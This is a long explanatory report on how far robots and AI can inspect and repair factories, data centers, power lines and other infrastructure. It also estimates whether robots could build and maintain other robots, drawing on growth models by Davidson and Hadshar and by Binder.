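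Machines are already good at detecting faults. Fixed sensors can monitor a motor all day, and walking robots can check places that have no sensors. According to Vedomosti, Hyundai has sent Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots around a car plant since 2021 to check equipment and look for oil spills and fallen parts. Novva Data Centers in Utah uses a team of Spot robots with thermal cameras that can reveal an overheating power unit before it fails.

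A Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000, and its maker says most customers recover this within 18 months, as Jacobs reports in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*. That implies savings of roughly $117,000 to $200,000 a year. A human guard costs about $150,000 a year, including benefits and shifts, so a robot could pay for itself through patrols alone.

Diagnosis is harder, because many faults come and go. In *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft describe how dirt on the end of an optical fiber can interrupt a network link only at certain temperatures or when something vibrates. The loose cable in Agility's robots was also an intermittent fault, because it reconnected whenever the robot stood up. A temperature sensor on the conveyor can show which bearing is hot, but if the shaft is bent, a new bearing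 will soon fail too.

Language models can help diagnose faults by comparing symptoms with manuals and fault records. Two Meta employees told WIRED that the company is developing AI software that they believe will let it hire less-skilled technicians for its data centres. In *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026), one technician says Meta wants "smart hands", meaning people who can just about follow the AI's instructions. The software would diagnose faults and a person would do the manual work. This is the employees' account of where Meta is heading, and there are no figures on how often the software is right.

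In a data center, software can also take many of the steps that make a repair safe. Hong and colleagues propose moving computing jobs off the equipment next to a repair before it starts. Meta is testing a robot arm made by Kinova for switching servers off and on. It already uses a much simpler device, a mechanical finger that presses a power button when a remote operator tells it to. The conveyor needs more care because, after the power is cut, the belt is still under tension, the metal is still hot, and someone could switch the machine back on.

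A robot may be unable to reach the fault it needs to repair. Spot can climb stairs, but a wheeled robot that Meta uses for inventory and fault inspection has trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Because Meta has few of these robots, staff steer them between buildings by remote control and open the doors for them. The robot's camera is also grayscale, so the robot can't tell a green status light from a red one.

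A repair can be easy to test if success is measurable. For example, a network link either carries data without errors or doesn't. At Hyundai's plant in Singapore, robot dogs followed workers and recorded what they did. AI software compared the recordings with a reference and raised an alarm if something was wrong. The same method could check a robot's repair, but a camera can't show whether a bolt is tight enough.

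### The steps that need hands

Rivière and Denain's February ratings put cabling inside a computer case in their second-lowest grade and furniture assembly in the lowest. Robots had handled cables that were easier to reach. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, though it took 27 seconds for each, and Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables on the front of a computer. Inside the case, the robot's arm blocks the view and may not fit, and flexible cables have to go through narrow gaps. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted the whole cabling job.

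The strongest evidence from a working factory comes from CATL, a Chinese battery maker. Assembly Magazine's *Battery Manufacturer to Deploy Humanoid Robots on the Assembly Line* (2026) describes the Luoyang plant where CATL's humanoid Xiaomo, built by the startup Spirit AI, plugs high-voltage test connectors into finished battery packs, a job that put workers at risk. Pandaily's *World’s First* reports that the robot succeeds more than 99% of the time and matches the pace of experienced workers, with three times their daily output. The extra output presumably comes from working around the clock.

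The connectors Xiaomo handles hang on flexible cables, which twist and sag, and the robot adjusts its force as it inserts or removes them. It also reports faulty connections, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL*. These skills are useful for repairs, but the battery packs are new and clean, the robot handles a known range of models, and CATL supplied the figures. A technician replacing a connector on an old machine may find it corroded, greasy or behind another part.

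In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained robots to drive a 3-millimeter screw, fasten a zip tie, and plug in an Ethernet cable and a charger. The company's π0.6 model could usually pick up the tool or the cable but often failed in the last millimeter. Driving the screw requires positioning the screwdriver's tip to within one millimeter, but the tip is about 10 centimeters from the robot's grip, so tilting the hand by one degree moves the tip 1.7 millimeters.

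The team trained π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations per task, then stopped changing it. A much smaller network took over for the hardest part, which usually lasts 5 to 20 seconds. This network receives a compressed summary of what π0.6 has extracted from the camera images, called the RL token, together with the movement that π0.6 proposes. Through practice it learns to improve the proposal. Leaving out averages, training maximizes

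Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the situation, a is the movement chosen and ã is the one π0.6 proposed. Q is the movement's estimated value, which is higher when success is likelier and would come sooner. The second term penalises departures from the proposal, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the robot has to search among all possible movements, and removing it hurt performance more than any other change the team tried.

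Practice raised the robot's success rate on the screw task from 20% to 65%. After practice, the robot took a median of 1.3 seconds to insert the Ethernet plug, compared with 4.6 seconds before practice and 2.9 seconds when people steered it. It also learned to press a stuck plug and wiggle it slightly, which none of the demonstrations had shown.

A 65% success rate is still low for a repair. If four such screws held the bearing in place and the robot had one try at each, it would drive all four correctly 18% of the time. Success rates were also lower when the robot had to do a whole task, because small errors in picking up the tool made the last part harder. The robot also only drove screws in, and didn't have to remove any that were rusty, painted over or worn smooth.

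This method may be difficult to extend to such screws because it depends on repetition. Each task took 400 to 1,000 practice attempts, with a person judging every result. For the Ethernet plug, two hours of training produced just 15 minutes of robot data, and resetting the equipment took up much of the remaining time. People can unplug a cable and let the robot try again, but they can't simply reset a rusted bolt once it comes loose. If the robot rounds off the bolt's head, the next attempt is a different and harder task. Developers would need a large supply of damaged parts or a good simulation of rust.

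Servicing robot vacuums is one of the tasks at which Generalist AI's GEN-1 reached 99% success, and it did the job more than 200 times in a row without intervention. Although this seems closer to maintenance, it is routine upkeep. The steps are known before the work starts, whereas someone opening a broken machine often doesn't know what needs to be done.

GEN-1 can cope with some surprises. When a washer slipped in its grip as it sorted car parts into kits, the robot put the washer down and picked it up again, braced it against a slot, or used its other hand. Generalist AI warns that such improvisation can also be a liability, because users also need a robot to avoid certain actions. Shaking a bag to settle its contents is harmless in a packing job, but tugging at the wrong cable in a running data center could disconnect other machines.

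Vedomosti reports that even in production work, dirt on a part or an object left beside the work area can confuse a robot. It also cites an October 2026 study by Germany's Fraunhofer research organization, which found that work requiring complex handling or improvisation still needs human supervision. Repairing a seized bearing involves both, with greasy parts.

### Repairs in data centers

Data centres should be among the easiest places to automate repairs. The floors are flat, the buildings are clean, and software usually identifies which component has failed. Many repairs also follow a fixed order, so the technician can start without knowing the exact cause.

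Hong and colleagues describe the order in which technicians try to repair a failed network link in Microsoft's data centers. The technician first unplugs the transceiver, a small module that converts between electrical and optical signals, waits a few seconds and plugs it back in. This is surprisingly effective, partly because it restarts the module. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber. If that doesn't work, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

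The team built prototype robots for the first two of these repairs. One has a narrow gripper that slides between cables, gently moves them apart and pulls out a single transceiver. It passes the transceiver to a second robot, which detaches the fiber, photographs its end, cleans it and reassembles everything. Inspecting a cable with eight fibers takes under 30 seconds, less than a trained person needs, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. If the robot can't confirm that the parts are clean, it requests human help.

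The narrow gripper matters because moving a cable can disturb the links next to it, so one repair can cause another fault. Hong and colleagues call this a cascading failure. The team had the most trouble with the dense cabling and the variety of parts. For example, the robots have to handle both flat fiber ends and ends cut at an eight-degree angle. Microsoft has since tested two industrial arms, one to clear cables out of the way and the other to insert a transceiver. The arms have completed the whole sequence on real equipment, but under laboratory conditions.

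Meta's trials are closer to everyday work. Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been handling cables at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They work under human supervision and are still slower than a person, though Bai reports that the results are considered promising. In Ohio, Meta is testing wheeled ABB robots with an arm mounted on a lift. They reseat components by taking them out and putting them back, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026).

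More than a year of trials in Altoona is a good sign that Meta thinks the robots could become useful, but weak evidence that they already are. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't do the cabling for a computer built around Nvidia's GB300 chips, which is among the machines that AI companies most want to keep running. Helen Oleynikova, whose company Exclaim Robotics is developing repair robots for data centers, told WIRED that the field has had many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution". As a competitor, she may have reason to play down other companies' robots, but her own company's are also prototypes.

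### What happens to maintenance jobs

When robots take over production but not repairs, maintenance makes up a larger share of the remaining work. In a hypothetical factory with 90 machine operators and 10 maintenance workers, replacing 80% of the operators with robots would raise maintenance from 10% of the jobs to 36%. If the robots needed five more maintenance workers, the share would rise to 45%. Maintenance employment would then have grown by half, while the factory's workforce shrank from 100 to 33.

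Large data centers are already near the end of this process. An analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* found that AI data centers typically employ 15 to 300 people. Meta's $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana is expected to have about 1,000 permanent jobs, or one for every $50 million invested.

At that ratio, saving wages is a poor reason to buy repair robots, and making repairs faster matters more than making them cheaper. If the site loses its value over ten years, it depreciates by $5 million a year per job, and an employee who costs $100,000 a year adds only 2% to that. Keeping 2% more of the equipment running would be worth about as much as eliminating the payroll.

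Robots could speed up repairs even if they work slowly. Hong and colleagues say a physical repair usually takes days from start to finish, or hours if it is urgent, and that automation could cut this to minutes. Most of that gain would have to come from starting at once, since a robot already in the data centre aisle wouldn't have to wait for a free technician. It would help much less in a factory where a mechanic is on call beside the line.

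One Meta technician estimates that the robots could take over up to 80% of some people's work if the trials succeed. Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started a program to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing trades. Both could be true, because if robots did 80% of the technicians' work and Meta had five times as many data centers, it would need as many technicians as before. But the remaining 20% would probably include the most difficult repairs, which would be a problem if Meta had spent those years hiring people only to follow instructions.

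### Better robots or easier machines

Developers can try to build robots that repair today's machines, or manufacturers can redesign the machines so that simpler robots can repair them.

To replace a bearing in one of today's machines, a robot would need enough strength to free the old one from the shaft and enough sensitivity to stop before damaging anything. It would have to remember which parts it had removed and notice when what it found inside the machine contradicted the diagnosis. Above all, it would have to handle parts it had never practiced on. Current robots can do some of this with familiar objects for up to about 15 minutes. The advantage of building robots for existing machines is that factories could keep their equipment, much of which will run for decades.

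Redesigning the equipment would make the robot's job much easier. A conveyor could hold each roller in a cartridge with two latches and a handle, all in standard positions. The robot would open the latches, pull out the roller with the bad bearing still inside and push in a new one. Somebody would still have to repair or discard the old roller, but they could do it at a bench, with good light and a fixture to hold the part. That is much more like the production work robots already do.

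Robots have handled data storage media for years. Tape libraries move cartridges automatically, and Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* describes a 2015 visit to a mostly dark Facebook hall in North Carolina where robots handled Blu-ray disks of old photos. These robots can be simple because every disk has the same shape. In ITPro's *Going robotic; how cloud data centres will get slicker*, an industry source named Beighton argues more generally that robots are already precise enough, so the innovation has to happen in the rack, helped by shared standards such as those of the Open Compute movement led by Facebook engineers.

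That underestimates the difficulty of handling flexible cables, but Microsoft's and Meta's experience supports the part about the rack. Hong and colleagues' robots would have been much simpler if all fiber connectors had the same shape. A former Meta employee told WIRED that data center equipment has always been built for human hands, so that every repair would take five minutes, and that redesigning everything will take time.

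Whether a redesign pays depends mostly on how often the part fails and how much a stoppage costs. Suppose a cartridge adds $200 to the price of each of a factory's 500 rollers, or $100,000 in total. If ten rollers fail each year, and the cartridge saves three hours of downtime each time at $5,000 an hour, the factory saves $150,000 a year and recovers the cost in eight months. If only one fails each year, recovering the cost takes almost seven years. A cartridge also makes the job quicker for a person, so a factory might adopt the new design and still see no reason to buy the robot.

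Spare equipment is another way to avoid urgent repairs. A data centre with a second network link can wait for a technician to repair the first. But Hong and colleagues point out that a spare for every link in a cluster of AI chips would be too expensive and use too much energy, and that one failed link can disable a significant part of the cluster. AI data centres therefore have a stronger reason than most data centres to make their hardware easy for robots to repair.

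Data centres may not need humanoids for maintenance. Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices says more and more customers want humanoids to run their data centres, partly because the halls could then be hotter and dark. Hong and colleagues instead expect many small robots. These share parts, cost less and can work at heights awkward for a person or a humanoid. If the hardware is redesigned anyway, a human shape has little advantage.

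Large cloud companies are well placed to make these changes, because they order equipment in huge quantities, can specify its design, and replace it every few years. A typical factory has machines of different ages from many manufacturers, and no manufacturer has much reason to make its bearings fit another company's robot. Automated repair is therefore likely to become common in new data centres well before it reaches old factory conveyors.

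## Whether robots can maintain power lines, pipes and other infrastructure

A power or water company has to repair whatever is already on the poles or under the road, whereas a cloud company can order racks that suit its robots. Much of the utilities' equipment is decades old, and the records may be wrong about where a pipe runs or how an earlier crew patched it. The equipment is also spread over huge distances. One Canadian utility's distribution lines would circle the Earth three times, according to Hydro-Québec's *Innovative technologies for a more reliable grid*.

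Weather and surroundings limit where and when a robot can work. A robot that repairs live power lines in Quanzhou, in southeastern China, tolerates temperatures from −10 to 50°C, according to State Grid's Quanzhou branch (2026). Its casing is rated IP54, which covers splashing water but not strong jets. Electric fields near high-voltage wires can disturb a robot's electronics. Radio signals fade quickly underwater, so a vehicle without a cable has to steer itself.

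Rescuing a stuck robot is also much more expensive outdoors. In a warehouse, someone may be able to free it in a few minutes, but a robot stuck in a gas main could block the pipe until a crew digs up the road. If a robot gets stuck on one job in 100 and each rescue costs $20,000, rescues add an average of $200 to the cost of each job.

### Inspection

Robots do far more inspection than repair, because inspection mostly avoids the difficulties of handling objects. Hydrus, a small underwater vehicle made by Advanced Navigation, films pipes, cables and the seabed. Rivière and Denain put its battery life at two hours and its price at $45,000, compared with over $1 million for competing vehicles. It can dive to 300 meters and has a range of 2 kilometers, according to Defense Advancement's *Advanced Inertial Navigation Systems (INS) for Reliable Navigation in Challenging Operational Environments*.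 Inspecting 100 kilometers of cable would therefore take at least 50 dives.

These figures are much lower than those announced at the vehicle's launch, when Unmanned Systems Technology (2022) listed a depth of 3,000 meters, a range of 9 kilometers and missions of up to three hours. Hydrus is also less independent in deeper water, since Advanced Navigation recommends using it without outside positioning equipment only down to about 30 meters.

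The company reports that Hydrus cuts operating costs by up to 75% for certain tasks, so an average customer would probably save less. Rivière and Denain infer from years of commercial use that its reliability is well above 99%. This inference is weak, because a vehicle that failed on one dive in 30 could still be useful if its operator could recover it and send it down again.

Drones can do similar work in confined spaces. Flyability's Elios 3, which costs $29,000, can survive collisions and make 3D scans without GPS. Rivière and Denain report that it can inspect boilers, cooling towers and mine shafts autonomously, so people don't have to climb into them. Oil and gas pipeline operators have long used devices called smart pigs, which travel with the flow and measure the condition of the pipe wall.

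Power companies have gone furthest in making robot inspection routine. In China's Hunan province, drones now patrol all power lines of 35 kilovolts and above, according to 湖南日报 (2026). They fly preset routes and photograph the towers and the ground beneath the lines, more than five times as efficiently as people on foot. The average customer's time without power fell by 43% between 2023 and 2025, but the utility also expanded repairs on live lines and improved its fault software, so the drop can't be attributed to the drones alone.

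State Grid, which supplies more than 1.1 billion people in China, used its AI tools for drone and substation inspection over 1.9 million times in 2025, according to its *社会责任报告 2025* (2026). The company also reports saving more than 830,000 hours of work. That equals a year's work for roughly 400 people, which is a small saving for a company of this size. If all of those hours came from inspection, each use saved about 26 minutes.

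Some faults don't show up in photographs, such as a porcelain insulator's loss of electrical resistance. Strings of these insulators hold a live wire away from its tower, and one faulty insulator can eventually cause the whole string to break. Technicians traditionally climb the tower and test each insulator by hand, which takes more than an hour on a 220-kilovolt tower with double strings, China Daily reports. State Grid's Taizhou branch developed a robot that cut this time by nearly half. In August 2025 the branch was starting trials on live lines to check that the electric field would not interfere with the robot.

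A newer robot tests a string of 35 insulators on a 500-kilovolt line in six minutes, with over 95% accuracy, according to Global Times' *China develops intelligent diagnostic robot for insulators on electricity transmission lines*. Its developers finished testing the complete system in October 2026, so it has little or no record of routine use.

When faults are rare, even a robot with 95% accuracy may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one insulator in 500 is faulty and the robot classifies both good and faulty ones correctly 95% of the time. Among 10,000 insulators, it would find 19 of the 20 faulty ones but also flag about 500 good ones, so fewer than one in 25 flagged insulators would be faulty. Retesting the flagged insulators would remove most of the false alarms if the errors were random, but not if something about a particular insulator caused the same error every time.

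Other robots travel along the wires. Electricity Canada's *LineDrone* (2020) describes a Hydro-Québec drone that lands on a high-voltage line with some help from its operator, then rolls along it and looks for corrosion. In Kunming, China, a snake-shaped robot inspects 10-kilovolt lines and gets past obstacles by itself, according to Xinhua's *Meet snake-shaped robot patrolling China's power lines* (2026).

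### Repairing live power lines

Repair crews can often work on a power line while it carries current, so customers don't lose power. The work is dangerous, and workers need heavy insulating clothing. Hunan's utility does about 90,000 such jobs a year.

Robots have begun to take over some power-line maintenance in China, mostly on 10-kilovolt distribution lines. State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company's *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (2026) describes a typical job, installing devices that keep birds off a pole. Staff inspected the robot and its tools, then an insulated bucket truck lifted the robot to the top of the pole. The robot found the mounting position with its cameras, then gripped, positioned and fixed the devices. Operators supervised and controlled the whole process from a terminal on the ground.

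The robot plans its own arm movements, but people choose the job, bring the robot to it and remain in control throughout. This makes it more independent than a robot whose operator steers each joint by hand. It still saves little labor, because the job needs an operator, a ground crew and a truck.

In July 2026, State Grid's Quanzhou branch used two of these robots together to install a switch 15 meters above the ground. They worked on opposite sides of the switch, connecting wires and removing a temporary bypass, while software planned their paths so that the arms didn't collide. The pair finished 30% faster than a single robot would have. Each robot can position its tools to within 4 millimeters, lift 20 kilograms per arm and do 22 kinds of job.

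The branch says the usual method would have cut off more than 800 homes for eight hours. Avoiding such outages is a good reason to work on live lines, but human crews can do that too. The robots make the work safer and spare workers from wearing thick insulating suits in the July heat.

Similar robots work in nine power units in Heilongjiang province, where electricians on the ground control them with a tablet. According to *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026), they connect new lines, trim branches and replace surge arresters, which protect equipment from voltage spikes. The robots are newer in Gansu province. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) reports that the Tianshui branch first used one in January 2026, to strip insulation and fit a grounding ring. In April the Gannan branch used a robot for similar work at an altitude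 of 2,980 meters, a first for the province's high-altitude areas, according to ChinaNews' *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026).

State Grid reportedly planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan, which Yang of the South China Morning Post converts to $1 billion. In *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, Li cites unnamed sources for the breakdown. The last column is calculated from the other two.

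| Robot | Planned number | Budget (yuan) | Budget per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, for inspection | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 (about $44,000) |
| Two-armed, for handling equipment and responding to faults | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 (about $88,000) |
| Humanoid, for live-line work | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million (about $735,000) |

The remaining billion yuan is for research and training. The plan doesn't show how many robots have been deployed, and even 5,000 inspection robots, at one per substation, would cover at most 5% of China's roughly 100,000 substations. The humanoids are budgeted at 5 million yuan each, 30 times the price of Unitree's average humanoid in 2025, so cheap general-purpose robots are evidently not ready for this work. Some of the money probably pays for insulation, tools and support.

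The case for inspection robots is stronger. Industry executives told Li that a human inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year, and that a robot becomes economical when its price falls to 600,000 to 700,000 yuan. The planned four-legged robots cost less than half that. Official estimates that each robot saves 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year are harder to believe, because to save that much a robot would have to replace about two inspectors or prevent some expensive failures.

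Another goal of the plan is for robots to do most high-risk tasks in key regions by 2027. That seems very ambitious, because several branches first used a live-line robot only in 2026.

Outside China, Hydro-Québec has developed line robots for more than 20 years. Its *ADVANCED ROBOTICS FOR OPTIMIZING ASSET MANAGEMENT* lists two, LineScout and LineROVer, that can inspect live lines and make minor repairs to them. Hydro-Québec reports that Britain's National Grid signed an agreement to use LineScout, a remote-controlled robot, where lines cross motorways and rivers.

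Some robots do only one job on power lines. In Sichuan, State Grid used a drone to place a de-icing robot on an ultra-high-voltage line, so workers didn't have to clear the ice. AssetCool, a British company, has a drone-carried robot that paints lines with a coating that lets them carry more current. According to a company announcement carried by Utility Dive (2026), a pilot with Hydro-Québec took this robot from development into early commercial use.

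### Pipes, turbines, transport and nuclear sites

The joints between sections of old cast-iron gas mains tend to leak. The American company ULC Technologies repairs them with CISBOT, a robot that a crew lowers into the pipe through a hole in the road. An operator at the surface drives it from joint to joint, where it drills into the joint and injects sealant while the gas keeps flowing. The crew can therefore dig one hole instead of many. Teleoperation is much less of a drawback here than in a laundry because the alternative is to dig up a street.

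Wind-turbine blades wear along their front edges, and technicians usually repair them while hanging from ropes. Aerones, a Latvian company, instead winches a robot up to the blade to sand, fill and coat the edge. Technicians control the robot from the ground and use its cameras to judge the damage.

Much railway maintenance is already mechanized. Tamping machines, which pack stones under the track, repeat a fixed cycle as they move along it. Work on the overhead wires is more varied. In 2024, West Japan Railway introduced a machine for this work that has a human-like upper body mounted on a crane. An operator sits in a truck, wears a headset and moves the robot's arms to trim branches or paint metal supports, supplying nearly all of the judgment.

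Few machines both find a defect and repair it. One that does is a road-repair vehicle from the British company Robotiz3d, which detects cracks with cameras and fills them automatically. It underwent a trial in Hertfordshire in 2024. Its task is narrow, and sealing a crack is much easier than rebuilding a collapsed road edge.

Nuclear sites have used remote handling for decades because people can't safely go in. At JET, a fusion experiment in England, operators maintained the inside of the reactor with two robotic arms on a long boom, which they controlled by moving a matching pair in the control room. They could feel the forces on the robot's hands. From 1998 they did major refits this way, including replacing much of the reactor's lining.

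Much of that success depended on preparation. JET's engineers knew the layout, designed parts for remote handling and rehearsed on a full-size model. At Japan's damaged Fukushima reactors, by contrast, nobody knows exactly what the melted fuel looks like or where all of it is. In November 2024, after delays caused by failed cameras and pipes arranged in the wrong order, the plant's owner, TEPCO, used a remote-controlled telescopic device to bring out its first sample of the fuel debris. The sample weighed less than a gram, and an estimated 880 tons of debris remain.

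### The irregular jobs that are left

Most of these machines are specialized because their jobs repeat. A gas main has hundreds of similar joints, and a wind farm has hundreds of similar blades. If a machine costs $5 million to develop and does 100,000 repairs, development adds $50 to the cost of each repair. If the repair comes up only 500 times, development adds $10,000, and the company will send a person instead.

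Many repairs are of this rarer kind. A plumber may have to reach a leaking valve behind a boiler, find that it doesn't match any modern part, and make an adapter fit. An electrician may open a wall and find wiring from three different decades. Each repair is small, but together they employ many people. In 2024, the US had roughly 820,000 electricians, 500,000 plumbers and pipefitters, and 120,000 power-line workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some of them build new systems, so the total of about 1.4 million jobs overstates the amount of repair work.

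A general-purpose robot could spread its development cost over all these jobs and use tools that workers already carry. But it would need abilities that inspection drones and gas-main robots don't, such as choosing among dozens of tools and recognizing when a drawing is wrong. Learning a task from one demonstration would help, but robots that learn this way still fail far too often to work on gas pipes or live wires.

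Live-line robots are slowly moving toward handling irregular repairs, which require a robot to assess an unfamiliar site and plan its work there. In September 2026 the robot maker Yijiahe and Huawei Cloud launched the Z200Pro, which they say can do this, according to 东方财富网's *亿嘉和与华为云联合发布配网带电作业机器人Z200Pro* (2026). Earlier models worked autonomously only in familiar situations. So far the evidence for the Z200Pro's new ability comes only from its product launch.

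### A power line after a storm

Suppose a storm drops a tree onto a rural 10-kilovolt line, snapping a wire, cracking an insulator and breaking a pole. The table lists the steps to restore power and how much of each step robots or software have done.

| Step | What robots or software have done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the section without power | State Grid's software diagnoses outages with over 96% accuracy | In service |
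| Find the break | Drones photograph lines on preset routes | In service for patrols; strong wind can ground them |
| Reach the site | People clear the road and drive the truck | Not done by robots |
| Disconnect and ground the line | Staff operate substation switches remotely; a crew still has to check and ground the fallen wire | Partly in service |
| Remove the tree | Remote-controlled robots trim branches near live lines | Trimming in service; lifting a trunk off a wire not done |
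| Plan the repair | The Z200Pro's makers say it can plan work at unfamiliar sites | Announced, with no storm repair reported |
| Replace the pole | People use a crane or digger | Not done by robots |
| Replace the insulator | A robot in Zhenjiang did this in 20 minutes | In service |
| Rejoin and tighten the wire | Robots connect wires to intact lines | Not done on a fallen wire |
| Restore the current | Staff close the switches remotely | In service |

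The Zhenjiang repair is the closest of these cases to an emergency. At 5 a.m. on August 25, 2025, staff sent up a robot to replace a damaged insulator on a live 10-kilovolt line, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). The robot could locate the wires and plan its own path. But the line was still standing, so most things were in their expected places.

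A fallen line is harder to repair because the wires may be tangled in branches and under tension, and can spring back when cut. The loads are also heavier. A robot that lifts 20 kilograms per arm can hold an insulator but not a concrete pole, which can weigh a ton.

The robots' main advantage also disappears when the line is down. They protect workers from live current and let customers keep their power during a repair, but in this case the power is already off. Once a crew has disconnected and grounded the line, they can work on it by hand without heavy insulating suits. A robot would still reduce the risk of falls, but the crew would have to bring it, set it up and do the remaining steps themselves.

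Robots that speed up only a few steps of a repair would not shorten an outage much. If the whole repair takes eight hours and robots can do steps that take a crew two hours, customers would still wait at least six hours, however fast the robots were. After a large storm, utilities are usually short of crews and trucks, and today's live-line robots need both. The robots would add repair capacity only if a crew could leave one working at a pole and drive on to the next.

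## Whether robots could build and maintain other robots without people

The number of workers limits how fast physical output can grow. Companies can buy more machines, but someone has to run and repair them, and the workforce grows slowly. If robots could do all the work of making and repairing robots, and of running the factories, mines and power plants that supply them, physical output could grow without more human workers.

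In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organization Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole network can reproduce itself. They don't expect any single robot to build a copy of itself.

### Three stages and their speed

In the first stage, AI can plan and diagnose but robots still lack good hands, so AI directs human workers. The workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a doubling from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, a tripling from running every firm as well as the top firms, and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs. The estimates rest largely on how much workers and firms differ today, which is weak evidence that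 AI instructions would close those gaps.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the robots could double in number. The first uses figures for all US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into more buildings and equipment, the total would double in about two years.

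The second estimate is how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to a year or two because someone would have to build new factories, then shorten it because AI would replace paid planners and engineers. Their final estimate is about a year in one passage and "a few years" in another. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

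Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In the third stage, microscopic machines would reproduce faster still. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and Davidson and Hadshar take this as evidence that machines could eventually double in days or weeks. But fruit flies eat material that other organisms have made, while robots need mines and chip plants.

The payback estimate assumes that AI can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, which is far from true today. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year at 40% of human speed does only one worker's job. At the same wage and price, it would take two and a half years to pay for itself, and by then it might be nearly worn out.

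### Growth and wear

If a robot economy makes new machines at a rate g and loses old ones at a rate d, then

growth rate = g − d

doubling time ≈ 0.69 ÷ (g − d)

Suppose the economy has 1,000 machines, makes 300 a year and loses 100. It grows by 20% a year and doubles in about three and a half years. If poor maintenance shortens the machines' average life from ten years to four, it loses 250 a year, and doubling takes 14 years. If they last less than three years and four months, it loses more than 300 a year and shrinks, even if its robots are good at assembly.

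Slow repairs also reduce g, because a broken machine produces nothing. If the machines ran 56% of the time instead of 83%, the economy would make about 200 new machines a year instead of 300, and its growth would fall from 20% to 10%.

By the same formula, the doubling time depends heavily on the robots' productivity. If a $100,000 robot does $40,000 of work a year and lasts three years, then g = 0.40 and d = 0.33, and the number of robots would double in about ten years. If each robot did $240,000 of work a year, the number would double in four months.

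The condition for growth can also be written as a ratio. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) divide the rate at which existing robots make new ones by the rate at which robots retire, then adjust the result for any effect of fleet size on each robot's productivity. The robot population sustains its own growth only if this ratio exceeds one. This threshold was more robust than the date at which humanoids would outnumber people, which varied widely between their scenarios. They could not estimate the ratio because they had no data on robots making robots.

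Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replaces the single rate g with US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He assumes AI that can do all human work, but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017. The detailed calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, starts from a balance that every industry has to meet:

output = supplies used up + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital

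Capital here means buildings and equipment, including robots. If nobody consumed anything and all industries grew together, the economy would double in about 1.2 years at today's operating hours. This estimate includes $30,000 for each robot body and the cost of computing. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, doubling would take 2.1 years. Binder also estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months.

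Equipment in these tables loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and buildings lose 2% to 4%, for an average of roughly 9% when people do the maintenance. If everything wore out twice as fast when robots maintained it, the doubling time would rise from about 15 months to 18. An economy as productive as Binder's could therefore keep growing despite mediocre maintenance, but one with today's robots could not. Repairs that robots can't do at all are a different problem, because the number of people available to do them would limit output.

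### The last human tasks

Suppose a share s of the work still needs people, and nothing can substitute for it. Even if every worker moves into those tasks, output can grow only to

maximum output = starting output ÷ s

Binder gives the example of people still doing one task in 20, which would let the economy grow at most 20-fold. At one doubling a year, it would reach that limit in a little over four years, and then grow only as fast as its human workforce or its workers' productivity. Reducing the human share to one task in 100 would add just 2.3 years of growth at the faster rate. Binder expects the machine economy to have automated the last tasks by then.

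His 20-fold figure also assumes that any worker can do the remaining jobs. If those jobs are repairing chip-making machines and only one worker in ten can learn them, output can at most double. The economists Jones and Tonetti use a less rigid model, in which tasks complement one another but some substitution is possible. Scarce human tasks still limit output in this model, though less abruptly.

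Repair is a likely candidate for these last tasks. Industrial robots now need one human technician for every 12 to 20 machines, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. At one per 20, the world's five million industrial robots would need 250,000 technicians, and a hundred times as many robots would need 25 million.

### The supply chain of one robot

Final assembly is a small part of making a robot, since labor accounts for only 8% of Unitree's production costs. Even if robots could do all the final assembly of other robots, people would still do much of the work that goes into the parts.

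| Part | What machines mostly do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and gearboxes | Cut metal and wind coils | Set up new products, change worn tools, load some machines |
| Magnets | Separate rare earths, heat and press the powder | Run mines, maintain the plant |
| Bearings | Grind and polish the rings | Load and adjust machines, though ZhaoFeng's humanoids now do some loading |
| Chips | Carry and process silicon wafers | Install, adjust and repair the equipment |
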